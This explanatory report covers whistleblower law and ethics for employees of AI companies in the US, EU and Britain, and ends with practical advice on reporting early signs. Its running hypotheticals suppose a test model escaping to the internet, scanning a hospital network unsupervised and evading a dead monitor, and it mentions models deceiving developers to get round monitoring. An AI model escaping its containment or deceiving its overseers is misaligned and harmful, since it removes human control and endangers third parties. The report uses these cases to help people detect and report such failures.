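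Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting, so SB 53 divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

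Suppose that a tester reports a violation in March and the company dismisses her in April for copying files to a personal laptop. If she shows that the report played some part in the decision, the company has to show that it would have dismissed her for copying the files even if she had never reported anything. Evidence that it had only warned colleagues for the same thing would badly weaken its case.

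A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. The order could matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise lose unvested equity before the trial ends.

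An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. SB 53 sets no scale of damages for retaliation, but its remedies add to those under other California laws. The law's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies to violations such as false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and it does not cover retaliation.

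### A test model reaches the internet

Suppose an employee of a large frontier developer sees a model under test reach the internet through a server that should only deliver software packages. She tells her manager the same afternoon. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on several facts.

Her legal protection depends partly on her job. She is a covered employee if she assesses the model for dangerous behaviour, but probably not if she maintains the office network and noticed the traffic by chance.

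Her case also depends on what the model could do and was doing. If it downloaded one missing file and stopped, she would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger on the scale the law requires. Her case would be much stronger if the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws and was scanning a hospital network unsupervised. She would have to explain why an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, was a foreseeable and material risk, but she would not need to prove that the model would have killed anyone.

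The company's published framework might make this argument unnecessary. If the company promised there to cut such models off from the internet during tests, the open connection is evidence that it violated the framework, which she can report. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", she has far less to rely on. A company that makes vaguer promises therefore gives its staff weaker legal protection, which is a serious flaw in an otherwise useful rule.

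The same goes for false statements. A claim in a public safety report that the test ran without internet access could be a violation if the company knew it was false. An honest and reasonable mistake would not be a violation, but she could still have reasonable cause to suspect one before anyone knew whether the false claim was a mistake.

The company might not have to report the escape to the state as a critical safety incident, even if the escape breached the company's own framework. Under the transparency rules, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

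Protection also depends on whom she tells. A report to her manager or the attorney general would qualify, but sending the same log to a friend at a testing organisation or to a reporter would not, however accurate it was.

### The older law that fills part of the gap

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a breach of a state or federal law or regulation. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the breach.

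SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside its definition of a covered employee to report breaches of the new transparency rules under this older law. The billing engineer could still have protection, then. If the dead monitor meant that the company had broken its framework, telling a manager would be a report of a legal violation. The engineer could also tell the Office of Emergency Services, because it is a government agency, without having to worry about whether an internal auditor was a covered employee.

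The California Supreme Court has strengthened the older law twice in recent years. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), it confirmed that the same divided burden of proof applies when employees sue under section 1102.5. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), it held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. A manager who signed a test report knowing that the monitor was off could not defeat the engineer's claim by arguing that he already knew.

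Employees outside the safety team have no protection under either provision if they report a danger that breaks no law. Independent contractors generally cannot use section 1102.5, so a freelance red-teamer would have to rely on the terms of their contract or on a court treating them as an employee.

### Why the federal financial laws reach only some reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company who can investigate. The act mainly covers employees of publicly traded companies and, since the Supreme Court's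 decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), employees of those companies' private contractors.

A broken monitor is not fraud in itself, but it could become part of a fraud if the company told investors that it monitored every test of its most dangerous models when it knew that it did not, and if the falsehood would matter to a reasonable investor. An engineer who had read that statement could report the discrepancy. But most engineers have no reason to read what the company tells investors, and one who complains only that the monitor is unsafe has probably not reported anything that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

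Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who suffers retaliation can go straight to federal court and recover double their lost pay, while under Sarbanes-Oxley they must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. Dodd-Frank can also apply to private companies, because securities law covers their sales of shares to investors.

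But Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have told the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law's protection from retaliation did not cover him.

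This puts employees at a disadvantage for doing what most companies ask, which is to report concerns internally. Someone who reports fraud internally at a listed company can still use Sarbanes-Oxley. But an employee of a private developer with no duty to file public reports usually can't rely on either law if they have told only a manager. They may go to the SEC later, but the company can dismiss them before they do, which leaves state law as their main protection.

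### Contracts and trade secrets

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC used the rule against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline for discussing the interviews without permission from its lawyers. KBR paid $130,000 to settle, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced. In 2023 a privately held company, Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

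These cases weaken two possible defences to the complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024, because a company can break the rule without carrying out its threat or being listed on a stock exchange. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. An agreement that prevented someone from warning another agency about a dangerous model would be illegal only if it broke some other law.

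Reporting a failure may also mean disclosing trade secrets, since the evidence may reveal how a model works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also allows them to include secrets in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it is one of the few American protections that a freelance tester can use.

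The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, or reports about a danger that is not a suspected breach of law. It also does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, so the engineer who gives the monitor's log to a lawyer may be safe from a trade-secret claim and still lose their job.

### The bill that Congress has not passed

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would have six years to bring a claim. PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary of the House version, lists supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress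 among the recipients of protected reports. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar clauses that force employees into private arbitration of future disputes.

They also praise it for protecting disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The federal government has used this standard for its own employees for decades. The standard does not require 50 victims, and it would be a large improvement on the first ground in SB 53 for someone who reports that a test model is on the internet.

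The bill may not protect very early reports, however. Legal 500 describes the protected subject as a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger, which is slightly different from the danger itself. An employee who tells a manager within minutes of seeing the model escape is reporting a danger the company has not yet had time to respond to. The bill's other main category, security vulnerabilities, concerns lapses that could let outsiders steal or acquire AI technology, so it may not cover this report either. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger as well as of a poor response to it.

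The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on January 3, 2027.

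#### Bills that could displace state law

The Great American AI Act, a House draft released in June 2026, also contained whistleblower protections and a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then split it into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside reviews. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, none about whistleblowers.

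The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements, and it names SB 53 as a target. It does not mention rules on retaliation, so California's whistleblower chapter might survive. But the chapter's more useful ground for protection depends on a breach of the transparency rules, so employees could lose it if federal law replaced those rules. Section 1102.5 would reduce the loss because it also protects people who report breaches of federal law.

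In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's revised summary of November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", the same article reports.

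### New York

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains no whistleblower clause. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, fills much of that gap. It protects current and former employees and some independent contractors who report an activity that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues find that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they single out New York as the exception.

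New York law therefore protects an employee who sees the test model reach the internet and tells a supervisor about the danger, even if the employee doesn't work in safety, cite a framework or predict 50 casualties. Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent or they reasonably fear that someone will destroy evidence. This protects many AI employees better than California's specialised law does.

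### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, and people working for suppliers and subcontractors. A supplier's data worker who sorts a monitor's alarms and a red-teamer hired for a week would both qualify.

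To be protected under the EU's whistleblower directive, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information they report is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. Breaches that are very likely to happen also count, as do attempts to conceal a breach. The person can report through an internal channel or to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

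Whistleblowers who go to the press are protected only if they have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action was taken in time. They are also protected if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or to believe that an authority would not deal with the breach properly or that reporting to one would bring retaliation.

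If the company then harms the reporter, a court presumes that it did so because of the report, and the company has to prove otherwise. The employee does not first have to show, as they would in California, that the report contributed to the decision. A contract cannot waive these rights. The company also cannot sue the reporter for revealing a trade secret if the report met the directive's conditions and the reporter had reasonable grounds to think that revealing the secret was necessary.

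#### The link to the AI Act

The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported an AI safety failure had to connect it with another field on the directive's list, such as product safety or data protection.

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. An employee who sees a test model escape could reasonably suspect a breach of these duties.

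The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. A report to an EU body can qualify for the directive's protection on the same terms as a report to a national authority. Insiders therefore have a named recipient with both legal responsibility for advanced models and technical staff who work on them, which SB 53 does not offer.

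The protection still has gaps. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the Commission treats the duties for systemic-risk models as covering their development. A company might argue that the act does not cover a model it never intended to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An employee with reasonable grounds to believe the act applied could still be protected, but the question might not be settled until after they had lost their job.

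Protection also depends on where the employee works. An employee in Dublin or Paris can rely on national law under the directive. An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but probably could not use European law to challenge a dismissal.

### Britain

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers through Britain's general employment law. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a past, present or likely failure of certain kinds. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

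This list is generous for employees of AI companies, because a danger to one person is enough, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer who believed that a manager had deliberately hidden a dangerous fault could report the concealment itself. The act protects employees, agency workers and some contractors, but generally not people who are truly in business on their own account.

The law sets the fewest conditions for protecting a report to the employer, and it also protects a worker who tells a lawyer while taking legal advice. Outside the company, protection is easiest to get for a report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body officially listed to receive reports on a particular subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit.

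No entry on the list of prescribed persons fits AI safety well. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, Ofcom about online safety, and the Health and Safety Executive about dangers from work activities. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects it assigns to someone else. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested some of the most capable models for their developers, is not on it. An employee who sees a test model reach the internet can go to the Information Commissioner if the model took personal data, but may have no suitable prescribed person to tell if it only broke through a safeguard.

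Staff can still tell someone else, such as the institute or a journalist, but the conditions are stricter. Broadly, they must not act for personal gain and must have a good reason for reporting outside the company, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation or an earlier report to the employer. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. If no prescribed person exists for the failure, a reasonable fear that the employer would conceal or destroy evidence can also be a good reason. The conditions are less strict for an exceptionally serious failure. The government could remove most of this uncertainty for staff by adding the institute to the list of prescribed persons.

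In Britain, contract terms cannot prevent a protected disclosure. A worker who loses their job can ask an employment tribunal for uncapped compensation, and does not need to have worked there for a minimum period. But a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it. This test is harder to meet than California's contributing-factor standard, especially if the employer can point to a real breach of its confidentiality rules.

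### How the protections compare

| Law | Who it protects | What the report must concern | Who can receive it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees; other state remedies also apply |
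| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A breach of law or regulation | Government agency, superior, or colleague who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a civil penalty |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
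| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agency, Congress, or someone at the company who can investigate | Reinstatement and lost pay |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement and double lost pay; possible award |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Superior, regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement and double lost pay |
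| EU directive with the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Internal channel, authority or AI Office; the public in some cases | Set by national law; the employer must disprove retaliation |
| Britain, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | A crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety, or concealment | Employer, lawyer or prescribed person; others on stricter terms | Compensation without an upper limit |

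Every law in the table except Dodd-Frank protects reporting inside the company, provided that the reporter and the subject of the report qualify. The laws differ more in how they treat contractors and dangers that break no law. EU law protects contractors best. An employee who can identify a danger but no broken rule is better protected in New York or Britain.

#### Enforcement

Most of these systems rely on employees who suffer retaliation to bring a claim themselves. Many American employees have agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration, where the claim and its result may never become public. Sarbanes-Oxley bars such agreements for claims brought under it, but SB 53 has no similar provision. A lack of published cases would therefore be poor evidence that AI companies don't retaliate against whistleblowers.

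The clearest enforcement in this field has been against companies over their contracts and against governments, and neither kind helps a particular engineer get a job back. The SEC has brought contract cases like those against KBR and Monolith for more than a decade. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five member states to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany, for failing to put the Whistleblower Directive into national law on time.

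From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the SB 53 reports the office has reviewed. The totals will leave out anything employees told only their managers, and the law does not require companies to publish how many reports came through their own anonymous channels.

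## When and how to report an early sign

Whistleblower laws mostly leave individuals to decide whether to report, and they usually have to decide before knowing whether the danger is real. Philosophers disagree about when someone in that position may speak out and when they must. They have written mainly about going public. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), going public raises more ethical questions than reporting to an employer or a supervisory authority.

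### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known criteria. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version for engineers and other workers in large corporations. De George permits them to go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors about their concern;
- their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, and they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

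They have a moral duty to go public only if they also have:

- documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
- strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

On this view employees owe their company some loyalty, but the duty to prevent harm outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* links the stricter test for a duty to the common moral rule that nobody has to make huge personal sacrifices for other people's interests. An employee therefore need not attempt a disclosure that will probably fail. Some philosophers deny that employees owe any loyalty, because a job is only an exchange of money for labour. Even if those philosophers are right, employees have good reason to ask inside the company first, because a manager may know of a harmless explanation and can have a test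 repeated much faster than a newspaper's readers can.

However, trying every channel can take too long. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) describes how Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get his employer, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and the financial regulator to deal with planners who were giving customers harmful advice. He went to the media in 2013. The bank dismissed the planners and the story led to a national inquiry, but Morris also lost his job. A later version of the criteria, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, allows for such cases by requiring only the internal procedures that are reasonable given the danger to others and the employee's own safety.

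In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon objects that reporting to a superior is safer for some people than for others. Employees risk less if they have long service, a senior position and credibility, and she argues that those with more privilege have a greater duty to report. At an AI company, that would put more responsibility on a head of research than on someone with a three-month contract.

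### Evidence and early signs

Requiring documented evidence for every report would be a bad rule for early signs. The engineer who found the nine-hour gap in the monitor's log cannot prove that anything dangerous happened, because the monitor might have been running and writing to a different file. Only the people who run the monitor know whether it was, so an engineer who waits for proof before asking them may never get it.

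De George requires documented evidence only for a duty to go public, while an employee needs only a concern to tell a superior. This distinction is easy to lose. Novakovic's summary, for example, lists documented evidence alongside the conditions for being permitted to blow the whistle at all. That standard is defensible for accusing a company in a newspaper, but an employee who remembers only that a whistleblower needs proof may apply it to a conversation with a manager and keep an early concern to themselves. The later version of the criteria helps a little because it also counts evidence accessible to the whistleblower, such as a log on a server.

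The criteria also include no step for regulators between the board and the public. A regulator can often keep information confidential, so reporting to one should require less evidence than going to the press, though more than asking a colleague.

### Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thought De George's theory was a poor fit for actual whistleblowing, because many whistleblowers suffer greatly for reporting, many fail to prevent the harm, and some reveal wrongdoing that was not going to cause harm. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis tested his own theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had advised against launching the Challenger. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission after the crew had died, too late to save them. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases.

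For Davis, whistleblowing is mainly a way to avoid taking part in a wrong. An employee has to speak out if they believe that the company is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. This duty applies only if they learned of the wrong through their work and belong to the organisation voluntarily. In Kenyon's paraphrase, their beliefs must also be justified and true.

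Davis's theory suits the person who wrote the test report very well. If that person learns that the monitor was off and lets managers go on using the report, their own work is now misleading the managers. The theory gives less guidance to the engineer who found the gap by chance. If the monitor crashed and nobody knew, there may have been no wrongdoing. The engineer cannot tell in advance whether the suspicion is true, so they cannot know whether they have the duty. Davis also limits whistleblowing to people still inside the organisation, which would exclude Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI after he resigned.

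### A threshold for speaking up

Someone with an early sign needs a rule for much smaller steps than a newspaper interview. A simple one is to raise a concern when

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the failure is real, H is the harm that telling this recipient now would prevent if the failure is real, and C is the harm a false alarm would do. The lowest p that justifies telling this recipient now is C/H.

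Suppose that releasing the agent based on the faulty test would cause $1 million of harm, and that each step in the table would prevent that harm if no cheaper step had worked. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague who runs the monitor | $100 of working time | 0.01% |
| Send the manager a written report, so that someone checks | $5,000 | 0.5% |
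| Ask the board to delay the release by a week | $200,000 | 20% |
| Go public | $700,000 in lost business, exposed secrets and damaged trust | 70% |

If the engineer puts the chance at 5 per cent, they should ask the colleague and write to the manager, but not ask for a delay. If the colleague then finds no other record of the agent's actions in those hours, and the engineer's estimate rises to 30 per cent, asking for a delay is justified but going public is not. Asking the colleague takes little effort and often produces the evidence needed to justify a more drastic step.

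The rule counts a step's full downside even when the alarm is true, so it sets somewhat too high a threshold for steps with large downsides. If the downside arose only when the alarm was false, the threshold for going public would be about 41 per cent, and the two lowest thresholds would barely change.

A more serious danger is that someone could misuse the rule to justify any step by imagining a big enough disaster. H includes only the harm that the proposed step would avert and a less drastic one would not, so the size of the disaster alone does not justify a step. With $100 million at stake, a 0.7 per cent chance would seem to be enough for going public, but if the board would stop the release when asked, telling the press prevents no further harm. Anyone who wants to skip a step should therefore be able to explain why it would fail.

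#### How fear moves the threshold

The engineer also has to consider the personal risk of reporting. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance that writing to the manager will cost them $400,000 in pay and unvested shares, an expected loss of $40,000. That is a real loss to the engineer, even though much of it is not a loss to society as a whole, because the company keeps the shares and pays somebody else's salary.

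If the engineer cares about harm to strangers as much as about their own money, their threshold rises from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent, because the cost is now $45,000 instead of $5,000. If they give costs and harms to others a tenth of the weight, it rises to about 40 per cent ($40,500 against $100,000). At a probability of 5 per cent, the first engineer would narrowly decide to report, while the second would keep quiet even though everyone else would want to hear about the failure.

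Nobody can calculate the exact chance that a gap in a log matters, but a rough guess is usually enough to choose between the steps, because most of them differ in burden by a factor of ten or more. A company also has more influence over the engineer's threshold for reporting than over anyone's courage, and can lower that threshold by making retaliation less likely and false alarms easy to check.

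### What happened to people who reported

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what whistleblowers go through. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Where a fact was missing for some people, they gave a range, with the low end assuming it was true of none of those people and the high end assuming it was true of all of them.

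Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside. At least 67 per cent made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had reported outside their organisation. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27 to 37 per cent) or unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in 43 to 83 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act was a reason in 40 to 83 per cent.

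These figures are not the odds facing someone who is deciding whether to mention a gap in a log. An engineer who tells a manager about a dead monitor, and whose manager has it fixed that afternoon, would not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. People become notable largely by reporting outside their organisation, so such lists exaggerate how often reports end up outside. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only successful ones, but they point out that an earlier study without the bias toward fame also found whistleblowers moving towards outside recipients. The sample also leaves out people whose employers quietly dismissed them and whose warnings changed nothing. Routine reports must greatly outnumber both the famous cases and the quiet dismissals, so the rate of retaliation for a first internal report is probably well below 57 per cent,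 but nobody can calculate it from this sample.

These whistleblowers were mostly reporting established misconduct rather than an early sign, which is another reason for caution. At least 90 per cent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80 per cent of cases it was continuing.

AIWI's *Case Studies*, which are closer to the subject, cover 22 cases at AI and technology companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. Outcomes for the named people vary widely. Shane Jones still works at Microsoft after complaining that one of its image generators produced violent and sexualised pictures. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but cannot find work. Three of the six have founded organisations.

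AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, which any well-known case will have had. AIWI also wrote in its newsletter that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its own table lists two of the six cases, Frances Haugen's and the Right to Warn letter, as external only. It selected the 22 from more than 70 it identified, and did not ask the companies for their side.

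The 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* date from March 2025 to February 2026. All became public through journalists, so they could not include an internal report that worked. AIWI thinks that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in each case, but this is hard to verify from press reports. Some of the cases, such as the one about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres, also have little to do with safety failures.

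An employee therefore cannot use either sample to estimate how likely a report is to succeed. The samples do give good reasons to prepare for retaliation and to know, before sending the first report, who would receive the next one.

### Making the report

The engineer should first write down what they saw, where and when, and who else has seen it. They should put any inferences in a separate sentence and leave out guesses about anyone's motives. In *The Sound of Silence*, a review of the research, Canada's public-sector whistleblowing agency found that whistleblowing is often hard to distinguish from exaggeration. People judge which it is partly by what they think the reporter wants, so a report that keeps to the facts leaves them less to guess about.

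The engineer can next check for innocent explanations by asking whoever runs the monitor whether the outage was planned or a second copy was running. They should decide beforehand how long to spend on this. An hour is reasonable if the release is a week away, but if the agent is still running without a monitor, they should send the warning at once and check afterwards. They should also use only systems they have permission to use, because searching a colleague's messages for proof could give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss the engineer.

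The report itself should be in writing, even if it follows a conversation, and should go to one named person who can have the test repeated, not to seven people at once, as Robbie Miller's email at Uber did. The manager is usually the right choice, unless the manager signed the test report. The message can be short:

> The monitor's log has no entries between 02:10 and 11:10 on March 3. According to the test report, the monitor ran throughout. I think it was off, but it may have been running without writing to the log. If it was off, we have no evidence of how the agent behaved in those hours. Please have someone check before Friday's release meeting and tell me by noon on Wednesday what they found. Could you also make sure nobody deletes the log?

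If a company's safety framework promises that such a monitor will run, a sentence citing that promise is worth adding, because in some places it can decide whether the law protects the report.

The deadline for a reply should depend on the decision that the report could affect, not on the company's usual time limit for complaints. If the manager replies that a second copy was running and attaches its log, the matter is settled, and the report has taken perhaps an hour of the company's time. The report is still unanswered if the manager says the gap is "not a concern" without giving a reason, or has not replied by Wednesday afternoon.

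The engineer should then escalate to someone who isn't responsible for the deadline or the mistake, such as the safety team, internal audit, the hotline or a director. They should forward the original message with any replies and state what remains unanswered. Ilya Sutskever added older grievances to his memo to OpenAI's directors to make the case look stronger, but the engineer should leave such grievances out because the recipient can check a single discrepancy much faster than a colleague's character. Telling the manager about the escalation is usually fair, unless the engineer has reason to fear that someone will destroy evidence.

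The engineer should talk to their own lawyer, not the company's, before taking documents out of the company's systems or telling anyone outside. AIWI recommends legal advice even before an internal report. That is sensible for someone who suspects a senior executive of hiding a failure, or who has a lot of unvested equity. It seems excessive for an ordinary fault, and if staff thought they needed a lawyer to report a gap in a log, they would report far fewer gaps.

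*Don't Blow the Whistle!* argues that telling those in authority is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and the cause, that legal protection usually fails, and that leaking is among the better options. This may well be right when the people in authority are the wrongdoers, but it is poor advice for an early sign, because a manager can open the monitor's log to see whether the gap is real and a journalist cannot. Leaks are not reliably anonymous either. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to work out who had access to the leaked information.

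### Contractors, auditors and emergencies

A contractor can follow the same steps but often cannot see the log. In that case, they need only describe what they noticed, such as an alarm queue that has been empty for hours, and ask for someone with access to the log to check it. They should send this in writing to their employer and, if the AI company's policy allows, to the AI company's hotline, so that the warning does not depend on a supervisor passing it on. They should also ask who at the AI company has received it.

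For an auditor, Davis's idea of complicity is more useful than De George's idea of loyalty to an employer. Readers rely on the auditor's report, and an auditor who signs a favourable one while doubting the test behind it helps mislead them. The auditor should put the doubt in writing to the company and to any director named in the agreement, and refuse to sign until someone resolves it. An auditor who finds something serious outside the agreed scope should report it to the same contacts and get legal advice on whether the agreement allows further reporting.

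When danger is imminent, stopping it comes before writing the report. If an agent is scanning a hospital's network at two in the morning, the person who sees it should phone whoever can stop it, or stop it themselves if they have the authority. An hour spent looking for innocent explanations could do more harm than a false alarm. If nobody at the company acts in time, De George's later wording would allow a call to the hospital, although the law may not protect the caller. This applies only to near dangers, because even a well-founded belief that AI may be catastrophic in ten years leaves time to use the other channels.

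### Advice services

An employee may not know whether a sign is worth reporting and may be afraid to ask a colleague. AIWI offers a service for this called Third Opinion. OAISIS, an organisation co-founded by AIWI's Karl Koch, launched it in December 2024 (OAISIS, 2024). Employees submit a question without confidential information. The service vets the question and arranges an anonymous exchange with independent experts.

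Third Opinion suits general questions. The engineer could ask whether a test is still valid if its monitor was off for part of it, and an expert could answer without knowing which company was involved. The expert could not tell them whether the monitor was off without seeing the log. For some questions, a description detailed enough to get a useful answer may identify the company or the project, and the employer may treat it as a leak, as OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers shows. Third Opinion cannot make a company act, so its answer can only help the engineer decide whether to report.

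AIWI also runs a Contact Hub that introduces employees to lawyers who work for free, and it lists organisations that offer grants for legal costs. Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office for AI could include advisers who help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a rule. If the law let employees give such an office confidential details, it could answer the questions that Third Opinion cannot. Beri and Baker also think stress affects whistleblowers' judgement, and they cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems. That is a good reason to talk to an adviser early, when the only sign of a problem is a gap in a log.

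### Acting together

Colleagues who report the same failure together should each write down what they saw before they compare notes. Otherwise a report signed by three people may reflect what only one of them saw.

Some AI workers have begun to organise across companies. In September 2026, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, two days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. The coalition aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Mishkin urged those who stay in their jobs to ask how they can use their leverage.

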